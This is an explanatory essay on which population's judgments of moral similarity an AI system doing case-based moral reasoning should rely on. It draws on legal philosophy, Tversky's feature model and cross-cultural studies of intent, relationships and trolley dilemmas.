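# Whose Judgments of Moral Similarity Should an AI System Use?

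## What it takes for an AI system to treat two cases as alike

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding earlier problems that resemble it and reusing the answers people gave to them. Doctors and judges work partly this way, and computer scientists have built programs that do so since the 1980s. When the problems are moral, a *case* is a described situation that calls for a moral verdict or for a decision about how an AI system should respond. A *precedent* is an earlier case whose verdict helps settle a new one. The method has some appeal for people who want AI systems to behave acceptably in situations that no list of principles covers. For instance, *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed collecting judged cases as a complement to written rules.

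An AI system that relies on precedents must be able to tell which ones a new case resembles. Any two cases are alike in some ways and unlike in others, so someone has to decide which features should affect the verdict (the *relevant features*, such as intent or the size of the harm) and how much each should count. A *similarity measure* turns these decisions into a rule a machine can use, which assigns each pair of cases a number for how morally alike they are. Groups of people disagree about what the rule should be, so a developer who builds one has to choose whose judgments to use.

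### Casuistry, courts and computers

Theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries used this approach, which they called casuistry. They examined the circumstances of a particular case instead of strictly applying an ethical theory. Feng and colleagues note that some modern scholars rejected casuistry because it lends itself to manipulation, while others have defended it in medicine, where reasoning from clear examples can link abstract principles to actual patients. The concern about manipulation has some merit, because an advocate who can choose which precedent counts as similar can reach almost any verdict.

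Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, use a stricter form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court follows a precedent because the two cases are the same, and argues by analogy when they are only similar. No two cases are identical, so "the same" must mean the same in all relevant respects, which leaves open what makes a respect relevant. In the entry's main example, a trustee wrongly gives property he holds for someone else to a recipient who paid nothing for it, and the court orders its return. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may follow the first decision, or it may *distinguish* it by ruling that reliance of this kind makes a difference. If it distinguishes the decision, the new ruling must keep every factor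 in the old one and still give the old result on the old facts.

Even describing a precedent involves choice. In a well-known case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The decision can be read as applying to beverages, to consumables, or to any article that may injure someone if its maker is careless. A case about a faulty ladder closely resembles this one only on the broadest reading.

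Common-law courts often have to follow earlier decisions they think are mistaken, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that individuals usually feel free to reopen a past moral judgment they have come to doubt. A developer who stores moral precedents therefore probably shouldn't assume that people will regard the verdicts as fixed.

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divide the machine version into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. For a moral question, these steps would work roughly as follows.

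1. The program turns the new case into a description, usually a list of features.
2. It searches its store for the nearest precedents according to the similarity measure, and may ignore any that fall below a threshold.
3. The program, or a person supervising it, accepts the nearest precedent or distinguishes it because of some difference that matters.
4. The program carries the verdict over to the new case, with changes if the two cases differ in ways that call for them.
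5. Someone checks the result, and the new case joins the store as a precedent.

Relevance already matters at the first of these steps. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who is reminded by a new patient of one he treated two weeks earlier. The reminder should come from the symptoms, not from something like hair colour. A physician who matches patients badly tends to find out, because the treatment fails. Moral verdicts have no comparable test, so checking them relies on the same kind of human judgment as matching the cases. A mistaken match can also affect later cases, since the program stores its result and may retrieve it again.

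The same problem may arise with large language models, although they don't usually consult an explicit store of cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares them with judges. Training data serve as precedent, and the model extends patterns in the data to new prompts. When several extensions fit past cases equally well, a judge chooses between them by appeal to justice, policy or principle, and Caputo argues that developers need some equivalent for models. The parallel is fairly loose, because it is hard to identify the precedent that a language model followed. Its similarity judgments are therefore harder to inspect than those of a program with a written similarity measure.

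### Why the cases don't settle the matter

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970) that "A is similar to B" has no definite meaning until the speaker adds in what respect. He called the phrase "little more than a blank to be filled". When looking at luggage at an airport, for example, a spectator notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and passengers care about destination and ownership, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. If he is right, even a very good program could not find similarity just by examining the cases.

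Counting the properties that two cases share can't show how alike they are unless someone first decides which properties are relevant. Suppose that every possible grouping of objects counts as a property. In a collection of *n* objects, any two then share exactly 2^(*n*−2) properties, one for each group that contains both. With ten cases on file, every pair shares 256 properties, so two thefts have no more in common than a theft and a broken promise. Most of these groupings are silly and nobody would count them, but excluding them requires a judgment about relevance that does not come from the cases themselves.

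Psychologists have mostly taken the criticism seriously without giving up on similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that similarity is flexible. They describe an experiment in which people rated a raccoon and a snake as much more alike once the researchers had mentioned pets. But they argue that similarity varies systematically, because comparing two things itself helps determine which respects count, and they note that people's similarity ratings agree fairly well. If they are right, a similarity measure can describe something real about how people think, though it would still describe particular people with a particular purpose in mind.

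The most influential account of how such judgments work comes from Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*. Earlier theories had treated objects as points in a space, a picture that some philosophers have since revived for moral cases under the name "conceptual spaces". Tversky instead treated each object as a set of features. If *A* and *B* are the feature sets of objects *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

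S(*a*, *b*) = θ·f(*A* ∩ *B*) − α·f(*A* − *B*) − β·f(*B* − *A*)

The first term covers the features the objects share, the second those only *a* has, and the third those only *b* has. The function f gives the weight, or salience, of a set of features, and θ, α and β set how much the shared and unshared features count. The formula describes a family of measures, and choosing one means choosing values for f, θ, α and β. Tversky wrote that the weights "may differ for different people", and they also differ with the task. On his account, people draw a short list of relevant features from everything they know about the objects before they compare them.

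Two of Tversky's findings make it hard to give each pair of cases a single similarity score. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea, so the direction of the comparison mattered. The other available options also mattered. When Tversky asked people whether Sweden, Hungary or Poland was most similar to Austria, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Much of that swing may be vote-splitting, since Norway presumably took choices away from Sweden, and the total Nordic share fell only from 49% to 40%. Across all twenty sets of countries, the average shift was also about nine percentage points. The effect looks modest, but it suggests that people's sense of which cases are alike can depend on which other cases they see.

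### A bag taken by mistake

The weights given to features can change which precedent a new case most resembles. Suppose that in a new case, N, a man picks up a stranger's bag, believing it to be his own, and the owner loses vital medicine that was inside. The system records whether the person meant to do it and whether serious harm followed, each as 0 or 1, so N has intent 0 and harm 1. The system also has two precedents. In A, someone deliberately steals medicine and is condemned. In B, someone takes an empty bag by mistake and is excused.

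The distance between two cases is the weighted sum of their feature differences, and a smaller distance means the cases are more alike. This is Tversky's formula with the shared features left out and the unshared ones counted equally in both directions. Group 1 gives intent a weight of 0.8 and harm 0.2. Group 2 gives intent 0.3 and harm 0.7. N differs from A only in intent and from B only in harm, so for each group, N's distance from A is the weight on intent and its distance from B is the weight on harm.

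| Precedent | Intent | Harm | Verdict | Distance from N, Group 1 | Distance from N, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deliberate theft of medicine | 1 | 1 | Condemn | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B: mistaken taking of an empty bag | 0 | 0 | Excuse | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The system excuses the man if it uses Group 1's similarity judgments, which place N closer to B, and condemns him if it uses Group 2's, which place N closer to A. Both groups accept both precedents and agree on the facts of N and on which features matter, but they disagree about similarity alone.

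The verdict here flips when the weight on intent crosses 0.5, so a developer would only need to know which of the two features a group cares about more, not the exact weights. With many precedents, or with harm on a graded scale, finer differences in the weights would begin to matter. The verdict also depends on the form of the measure. If shared features also counted in favour of similarity, N would move closer to A, because both involve serious harm. Once shared features counted more than three times as heavily as unshared ones, even Group 1's weights would lead to the man being condemned.

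### "Treat like cases alike"

Neither group is being inconsistent, because each treats alike the cases it sees as alike. In the chapter "Justice and Morality" of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) explained why the maxim "treat like cases alike" can't decide between them. Any set of people will resemble each other in some respects and differ in others, and until someone establishes which respects are relevant, the maxim remains "an empty form". It isn't unjust to punish red-haired murderers like any others, but it would be unjust to ignore the difference between sane and insane ones. In Hart's account, justice combines this constant maxim with a varying test of relevance.

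When an official applies an existing law, the law determines which cases count as alike. It can't do this when people ask whether the law itself is just, and Hart thought that the answer may then vary with the moral outlook of a person or a society. He pointed out that officials could administer a law barring Black people from public parks with perfect impartiality, and the law would still be unjust. Likewise, an AI system can apply a similarity measure with complete consistency even though many of the people it affects reject that measure.

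Hart's partial answer was that the purpose of a rule sometimes makes the relevant features fairly plain. If a law exists to relieve poverty, for example, the relevant feature is the claimants' need. An AI system with a narrow, agreed task might get quite far this way. It's less clear that this would help with the bag case, where the two groups seem to disagree about what blame is for.

In *The Empty Idea of Equality*, the law professor Peter Westen (1982) drew the more radical conclusion that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own and that lawyers should stop using it. He reasoned that any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so "alike" can only mean alike according to some moral standard. Anyone who has that standard can apply it to each person directly, so comparing people adds nothing. The bag example partly supports him. With Group 1's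 weights and these two precedents, the verdict matches intent for every combination of the two features, so the rule "condemn those who meant to do it" would give the same results without precedents or distances.

Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, replied that rules have the same weakness. If Burton is right, a developer can't simply replace the cases with written rules. The United States Constitution protects "the freedom of speech". Suppose one state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, and another makes it a crime to hang anybody, including the governor. Both acts could express a political opinion and both harm the governor's interests, so the words of the rule don't separate them. Burton argued that judges find the cases easy because hanging an effigy is more like giving a critical lecture, and hanging the governor is more like killing one's spouse. One could add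 a second rule for interpreting the first, but that rule would need interpreting too, and so on without end. The rule for the bag has the same problem if the man half-suspected that the bag wasn't his and didn't check. The natural way to decide whether he meant to take it is to compare his case with clearer ones.

Burton's reply doesn't refute the charge that the maxim is empty, and he conceded that finding moral grounds for calling two cases alike is "no small problem". But he showed fairly convincingly that switching to rules won't remove that problem. Developers who govern a system by written principles still need someone to judge which cases are alike in order to apply those principles.

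### Features, weights and verdicts

The two groups in the bag example differ only in their weights. In practice, people can also disagree about the features or the verdicts on precedents, and a developer can ask them about each separately.

A feature missing from the description can't affect how similar two cases come out. Some people may think it matters whether the man was careless, for example because he never read the name tag on the bag. No setting of the two existing weights could express their view, so the table would need a third column. So it matters who compiles the list. Medin and colleagues describe a study in which beginners sorted physics problems by their surface features, while experts sorted the same problems by the underlying principles. Lists of features may also be less basic than they look. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, argues that people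 identify features by judging similarity. Someone who records "intent" as present in both a planned theft and an impulsive one has already treated the two as alike in that respect.

Weights are probably harder for people to state. Tversky had 40 people list the features of twelve vehicles, while another 48 rated how similar the vehicles were. Counts of common and distinctive features had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, which rose to 0.87 when he took account of how many people had mentioned each feature. He warned, though, that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name, even if it has little effect on their sense of similarity. When he derived the weights from the similarity ratings themselves, the correlation reached 0.94. Some of that gain is to be expected because the weights were fitted to the same ratings they were used to predict, and a result about vehicles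 may not carry over to moral cases. Still, it gives some reason to infer weights from people's comparisons instead of asking people to state them.

People can disagree about the verdicts on precedents even when they agree on everything else. Suppose a third group shares Group 1's weights but thinks people deserve blame for taking a bag by mistake, even an empty one. For this group N is still closest to B, but its verdict on B is to condemn, so it condemns the man in N too. Groups 2 and 3 reach the same verdict on N for different reasons, and they may well disagree on the next case. A developer who collected only verdicts on N would see agreement between them.

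A machine can learn something about relevance from past decisions, but people still have to answer some of the questions about features and weights. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) describes a system that uses decision trees to find the features that best separate past outcomes. Past decisions don't always reveal the weights, however. Precedents A and B fit any weights at all, and only a case in which intent and harm point in different directions, as they do in N, can show which feature a group cares about more. Even with plenty of data, people still decide which features the machine may use. One of the system's tests used records of 6,172 American defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. The system was right about 66.3% of the time whether or not the records included race. The researchers had tried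 leaving race out because they regarded it as a protected feature, a reason that doesn't depend on the accuracy figures.

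## How far different populations disagree about which cases are alike

A developer's choice of population matters only if populations differ in how they judge similarity. If people everywhere gave the same weights to intent and harm, the developer could collect judgments from whoever was easiest to reach, and the man who took the wrong bag would get the same verdict. Psychologists and anthropologists have gathered a fair amount of evidence on whether populations differ, but most of them asked people how bad an act was, and few asked how similar two acts were.

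Verdicts still give some information about which cases people consider alike. Suppose researchers describe a theft in two versions that differ only in whether the thief meant to do it. If a group gives both versions the same verdict, it treats them as alike in that respect. If the verdicts differ, the size of the gap roughly indicates how much weight the group gives to intent.

People can give the same verdict on two cases without seeing them as alike. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. In some versions the people hit would die, and in others they would suffer severe injuries with no life-changing consequences. This made no detectable difference to either group's answers. Participants presumably still saw killing someone as different from injuring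 him, but the change applied to the one person as well as to the five, so its effects probably cancelled out. Verdicts can also appear unchanged because they were already at the end of the scale, or because the sample was too small to reveal a shift.

How harshly a group judges overall does not show which cases it considers alike. One group may condemn every theft more severely than another and still see the same gap between a deliberate theft and a mistaken one.

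### Sorting by rule and by resemblance

Populations might differ in how they group things in general, not only moral cases. *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues, 2002) tested this with European American, Asian American and East Asian students. In one experiment at the University of Michigan, each student saw a drawing of a flower-like object below two groups of four similar drawings. The object shared one feature, such as a long stem, with every member of one group. It had more in common overall with the members of the other group, though no single feature linked it to all of them. A student could therefore place it in the first group by a rule or in the second by general resemblance.

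The wording of the question mattered. When the researchers asked which group the drawing "belongs to", all three populations mostly followed the rule, in 67% of answers on average. When they asked other students which group it was "most similar to", European Americans still followed the rule in 69% of answers, but Asian Americans followed it in only 46% and East Asians in 41%.

That is a wide gap, but only 18 students from each population answered the similarity question, and the finding has not replicated well. In five of six later experiments with the same kind of task, Americans recruited online and at a university consistently preferred overall resemblance. Korean undergraduates in the sixth did show the original effect of wording, mostly following the rule when classifying and mostly going by resemblance when judging similarity. The Americans showed no such difference, and they relied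 on resemblance more than the Koreans did, which is roughly the opposite of the original finding. A developer shouldn't assume that Western raters (the people who supply judgments for a system) judge by rules and East Asian raters by resemblance.

Another of the 2002 experiments comes closer to reasoning from precedent. Students learned that an imaginary animal came from Venus if it had at least three of five listed features, and otherwise from Saturn. They practised on ten animals, then sorted new ones. Half of the new animals belonged to one planet by the rule but looked very much like a practice animal from the other. Students made more errors on these animals than on the rest, and the increase was larger among East Asian students than among either American group. When other students had no rule and relied on memory of the practice animals, the three populations did equally well. So remembered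 examples seem to have influenced people to different degrees even when they had memorised the same rule. The result is suggestive at best, because the experiment included only 28 East Asian students, divided between the two conditions.

### Intent

The evidence on moral features is better, and for intent it includes a story very close to the bag case. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, questioned 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine. Each person heard four short stories about a theft, a blow to another person, the poisoning of a village well and the breaking of a food taboo. In the theft story, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either on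 purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what people would think of him.

Across all ten societies, intent raised the odds of a harsher rating about fivefold. The effect was largest for theft, where the odds rose 20-fold, and smallest for the food taboo, where they rose 1.5-fold, a result on the edge of statistical significance. "Intent" here also covers motive. Some versions described only a motive, such as whether the man had seen valuables in the bag, and the researchers pooled these with the others because the effects were similar.

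The societies differed most over theft. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa judged taking something deliberately much more harshly than taking it by mistake. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji, intent made little or no difference to how people judged theft or poisoning. If these judgments can be taken at face value, a system built on them would probably treat an innocent mistake and a deliberate theft as alike, while one built on judgments from Los Angeles would not. The effect of intent on judgments about the food taboo hardly varied between societies, because it was small everywhere.

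The small samples limit conclusions about any single society. Each society had about 32 participants, and each participant heard one version of the theft story, so a comparison within a society is between two groups of about 16. That is enough to detect the gap in Los Angeles, but not to distinguish a small effect of intent from none.

The social scientist Dan Sperber raised a more basic objection in a 2016 post for Cognition and Culture, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*. He doubted that phrases such as "bad person" or "on purpose" have close enough equivalents in every language to make the numbers comparable. He also noted that the Yasawans gave similarly mild answers to every story, from the food taboo to the poisoned well, perhaps because they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to respond. The theft story also takes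 place among strangers, while on Yasawa nearly everyone knows everyone else. Clark Barrett replied in the comments that differences of interpretation might explain "some, much, or all of the variance". His team had chosen to cover many societies and stories in a comparable way, which meant understanding each one less well.

Sperber's point about translation is hard to answer, but a second set of stories in the same study is evidence against the idea that Yasawans simply pointed to the middle of the scale. In these stories a man hits someone, and only his reason changes. Yasawans judged him less harshly if he was defending himself, or if he needed to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire. They were not more lenient if he had joined in what he wrongly took to be a real fight, or if he had a history of mental illness, though people in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa largely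 excused him in both cases. Yasawans seem more likely to have had a different view of which excuses count than to have misunderstood the scale.

The societies also agreed a good deal in this second set. All of them accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses, and none excused a man who hit a weak person because he believed, unlike the rest of his community, that toughening people up was praiseworthy.

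### Which cases, and for what purpose

Five years after the ten-society study, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argued in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that no population has a single weight for intent that a developer could look up. In their view, people everywhere take intent into account in some contexts and ignore it in others, and this varies more between contexts than between cultures.

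The data from the ten societies only partly support Barrett and Saxe. The effect of intent varied about as much between societies (variance estimate 0.26) as between stories (0.25). It also depended on the particular pairing of society and story, with a variance of 0.23. Barrett and Saxe emphasize a larger figure for the combination of society and story, 0.64, but that figure describes how harshly each society judged each story overall, so it doesn't bear directly on intent. Culture does matter, but a weight for intent measured with a story about theft might be badly wrong for a story about poisoning, even in the same village.

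Some of Barrett and Saxe's best examples come from the United States, where people gave intent so much weight in the theft story. American adults with no legal training tend to ignore intent when judging someone who broke a speed limit. American students hold a truck driver who hits a cyclist more liable if he was driving for a business. American law makes the owner of a wild animal pay for the damage it causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

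Whether people treat two cases as alike also depends on the purpose of the judgment. Americans without legal training think that the victim of an accident should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm, but juries reserve punitive damages for conduct such as reckless indifference. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts disregard intent in accidents and first offences because they aim to restore peace between people who have to go on living together. They pass serious or repeat offenders to the formal courts, which require evidence of intent. In both populations, a deliberate and an accidental injury can be alike for deciding compensation but not for deciding punishment. If a developer asks only whether two cases are "morally similar", raters have to guess which purpose is meant.

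Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found a similar division during long-term fieldwork in Madagascar. The people they lived with believe that incest brings disaster on the whole community, including failed crops and dead children, whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people distinguish between kicking over a neighbour's bucket and stumbling over it. The person must replace a broken bucket in both cases. An apology settles the matter after an accident, while a deliberate kick leads to a fight, a hearing before the village assembly and perhaps further compensation. Someone who had studied only the belief about incest might therefore report, wrongly, that the Malagasy don't care about intent.

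Intent even played a part in their thinking about incest. Astuti and Bloch told a couple of people about a brother and sister who were separated at birth and later became lovers without knowing they were related. The listeners said that the siblings were not at fault but that misfortune would still strike their families. Whether intent appears to matter in this case therefore depends on whether people are asked about blame or about consequences.

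Inherited taboos fell in between. If someone breaks a taboo connected with hunting sea turtles, the punishment falls on the canoe, which will never catch another turtle, so the hunter's state of mind seems not to matter. But when Astuti asked 15 adults about a foundling who grows up without knowing which foods his birth family may not eat, about 80% said that the taboo would not affect him, because he doesn't know of it. These findings show that the answer a researcher gets about intent depends heavily on which verdict the researcher asks for. They come from a small study and informal conversations, so they can't establish how common such views are.

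Some apparent differences over intent may concern a feature that the researchers left out. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may regard putting any substance in a shared well as reckless. They would judge an "accidental" poisoning harshly because the person took an unacceptable risk, not because they are indifferent to intent. A system that records only intent and harm can't distinguish these two attitudes. It would handle poisoned wells correctly for such a group but might go wrong with accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

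Evidence from Fiji also suggests that the difference over accidents is not just a product of one questionnaire. Barrett and Saxe describe an experiment comparing indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The Yasawans judged accidental harms more harshly than the other groups. They also responded more strongly when the experimenters first drew their attention to people's thoughts, which suggests that they can use information about intent readily enough but don't always do so by default.

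### Long ago and far away

According to one influential theory in psychology, adults see moral rules as binding on everyone at all times, whatever the authorities say, and regard only conventions as local. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested this theory with 237 adults in five small-scale societies, Storozhnitsa and urban California. Participants heard about seven plainly harmful or unjust acts, including theft, rape, wife-beating and the bribing of a witness. They rated how wrong each act was, then rated it again as if a local authority had called it "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened far away in another society.

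In all seven societies, people condemned the acts less severely when they were distant in time or place, though they still thought the acts were bad. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed a weaker tendency in that direction. The Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments a great deal and the Yasawans very little, with the Californians in the middle, so the variation doesn't look like a contrast between the West and everyone else.

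How much distance and authority mattered to each population also depended on the act. These factors made relatively little difference to how the Ukrainian villagers and the Shuar, an indigenous people of South America, judged a man who cheats a stranger in a market. Among Californians, Yasawans and the Tsimane', another South American people, the same factors affected judgments of that story more than judgments of the others.

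The design may have exaggerated the overall effect. A person who begins at "extremely bad" can only move in one direction, so careless answers alone would produce some softening. Asking people to reconsider the same act three times in a row may also suggest that their answer should change. Fessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reported what people in the distant place would think. They doubt this explains the pattern, partly because people tend to romanticise the past, and imagining the stricter morals of earlier times should have made their judgments harsher.

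If the effect is real, anyone whose precedents span several countries or decades faces an awkward choice. Fessler and colleagues remark that in everyday conversation people in many of these societies seem to endorse moral rules that apply everywhere. If asked to list the relevant features of a theft, they would probably leave out how far away it happened, even though their verdicts vary with it. A similarity measure inferred from the verdicts would therefore include distance, while one built from the lists would not. It isn't obvious that the verdicts are the better guide, because people might well disown the influence of distance if someone pointed it out.

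### Who did it to whom

The same act can also seem better or worse depending on the relationship between the people involved. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, asked 454 Chinese adults to imagine being the victim of various wrongs committed by a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. In one story, you do 80% of a job and the other person gives you only half the payment. The average rating for such acts on a seven-point scale of immorality ranged from 4.86 for a parent to 5.50 for a salesperson.

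A second experiment, with 236 Chinese students, showed that closeness doesn't excuse everything. The table shows how wrong the students rated unfair and disloyal acts on average, again out of seven.

| Person responsible | Unfairness | Disloyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Superior | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Colleague | 5.14 | 5.11 |
| Salesperson | 5.29 | 4.83 |

The students minded unfairness least from a parent and most from a salesperson, but they minded disloyalty most from a parent and least from a salesperson. A single weight for "close relationship" couldn't reproduce this, because closeness makes one kind of wrong less serious and the other more serious. A similarity measure would have to include the combination of relationship and wrong, or use separate weights for different kinds of case. The differences are modest, about half a point on the scale.

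In their third experiment, Ding and colleagues asked 301 Chinese and 273 American participants to judge the same kinds of act the students had judged. The Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more strictly than the Americans did, but judged parents less strictly. The researchers conclude that relationships influence Chinese judgments more than American ones. A system based on the Chinese answers would therefore place a parent's unfairness further from a salesperson's than one based on the American answers would.

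This comparison needs some caution because the Americans averaged nearly 44 years old and the Chinese participants about 28, and people may well think differently about their parents at those ages. There also seems to be a reporting error, since Ding and colleagues give exactly the same confidence interval for the difference between relationships in the second and third experiments, although one used a 7-point scale and the other a 100-point scale. The interaction between culture and relationship was strong enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but these samples can't show how much of it is due to culture.

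### Sacrificing one person to save several

Philosophers and psychologists have long used stories about a runaway trolley to study when people will accept killing someone to save more people. In "Switch", the trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In "Loop", the side track leads back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person standing there. In "Footbridge", the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

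*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to all three cases from about 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across the countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but acceptance varied a lot. Americans were among the most willing to sacrifice one person, and people in China and Japan were among the least. The researchers point out that earlier studies may have exaggerated the difference between East and West because they often compared just these countries.

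For similarity, the gaps between the stories matter more than the levels. The gap between Switch and Loop was about the same size in all countries with large samples. These two stories differ mainly in whether the victim's death is a side effect or the means of saving the others, so populations may give that feature roughly equal weight. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied considerably between countries. It varied more among the countries with large samples, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. Footbridge adds the use of physical force against someone, and populations apparently disagree about how much that matters. A system judging a new case of pushing could reasonably borrow the verdict from a case of diverting in a country where the gap is small, but not in one where it is large.

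Jiang and Harvey's later comparison loosely fits this picture. Both groups, 94 English and 94 Chinese participants, were more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man. The overall difference between the two nationalities was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.075). The English were more willing to act in the side-track story, but there was no detectable difference on the footbridge, so the Chinese participants treated the two stories as somewhat more alike. The same pattern is stronger in an older study that Jiang and Harvey cite, where 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese participants would divert the trolley, and 39% and 22% would push the man. The gap between the two stories was therefore 42 percentage points for the Americans and 30 for the Chinese.

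Some of the variation in acceptance may reflect what people are willing to say. In the 42-country data, acceptance of sacrifice was higher where people find it easy to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three stories. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, so the opinion is riskier to hold where friends are hard to replace. Jiang and Harvey asked English and Chinese participants to estimate how many people out of 100 would consider the sacrifice acceptable. The two groups gave similar estimates, but the Chinese participants were less willing to act themselves. A developer would therefore find a difference between these two populations by asking "What would you do?" but might not find one by asking "What would people accept?"

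*Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, reports high acceptance of sacrifice, so such acceptance is not limited to rich industrial countries.

### Weights for nine features at once

Research on self-driving cars comes closest to measuring whole sets of weights. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built an online game in which a car's brakes fail and the player decides who will die. The game varied nine factors together, including the number of people on each side, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers used about 40 million decisions to estimate how much each factor changed the chance that players would spare someone, which is much like the weight on a relevant feature. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer,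 and the young over the old. Players' chance of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than their chance of sparing old ones.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also favoured women and physically fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly, than players elsewhere.

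The three clusters don't establish that a developer needs three similarity measures. The method groups countries step by step whatever the data look like, so the number of clusters depends on where the analyst stops. The researchers also put all nine preferences on a common scale before grouping the countries, which gives a preference that hardly varies as much influence as one that varies a lot. Countries in the same cluster can also differ. The preference for sparing people who cross legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, yet it varied between individual countries and was weaker in those that were poorer or had weaker legal institutions.

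That last pattern makes some sense, because people who see others break minor rules every day may mind it less. Players from countries with greater economic inequality also distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. The weights seem to reflect local conditions, some of which people might not want built into a machine. Even a widely shared weight can be controversial. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

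The players were self-selected, and the researchers warn that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word on what any society prefers. They describe the sample as arguably close to the internet-connected population interested in driverless cars. National samples ranged from 101 players to more than 448,000, so some countries' positions are far less certain than others'. The 42-country trolley data came from the same website, and its participants were also self-selected. Of the roughly 20,000 people there who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college.

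Nearly 500,000 Moral Machine players gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences, and their effects on the strength of the preferences were small. This gives some reason to hope that a skewed sample still shows the correct direction of people's preferences, though people who would never visit such a website may think differently.

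### Same direction, different weights

Populations seem to agree fairly well about whether a given feature makes an act better or worse. None of these studies found a society that clearly excused deliberate theft and condemned taking something by mistake, or a country that preferred pushing the man to diverting the trolley. The relationship between the parties may be an exception, since its effect changes direction with the type of wrong. Populations differ mostly in how much weight they give a feature, and the weight given to intent depends about as much on the type of case as on the population.

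A developer's choice of population will therefore often make no difference. A deliberate theft that causes great harm will resemble other serious crimes under almost anyone's weights. The choice matters when some features of a case make it resemble one group of cases and other features make it resemble a different group, as in the bag case. Developers could look for such cases in advance and focus on them when comparing populations.

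We still don't know how far populations disagree about similarity itself, because none of these studies compared moral similarity matrices across cultures. A *similarity matrix* is a table of similarity scores for every pair in a set of cases. Norenzayan and colleagues did ask about similarity, but for drawings of flowers and houses, and the research on moral cases collected verdicts or choices. Verdicts only rate cases from good to bad. If people think that a theft and a cruel rumour are equally wrong, the two get the same rating, although few people would use one as a precedent for the other.

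A matrix could also reveal features that researchers never thought to vary, such as recklessness, which may explain some judgments of the poisoned well. Researchers would need scores for 190 pairs from each population to build a matrix for just 20 cases, and Sperber's doubts about translation would apply to every pair.

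## Who has a claim to decide which similarities matter

Even if researchers built a similarity matrix for every population, a developer would still have to choose which to use. The developer could turn to domain experts, the people a decision affects, the system's users, the general public or a local community. It could also use its own judgment, or try to work out what fully informed and careful judges would think. Each option has something in its favour, whether knowledge, a stake in the outcome, consent or accountability for mistakes.

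### What a survey can settle

A survey of similarity judgments shows only what people think. Even if 90% of raters say that the man who took the wrong bag is like a thief, they could all be mistaken. Majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and an accurate survey at the time would have recorded that. Philosophers often make the general point that facts about what people do or believe can't by themselves show what anyone ought to do.

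A survey can still settle the matter if someone adds a moral premise. If a developer accepts that the people who live under a system's verdicts should decide which cases are alike, a survey can show what those people think. But the survey can't support the premise itself, and every choice of rater pool (the population from which the raters come) relies on a premise of this kind. A developer who recruits from the cheapest online platform has in effect decided that its users' judgments should count, probably without noticing.

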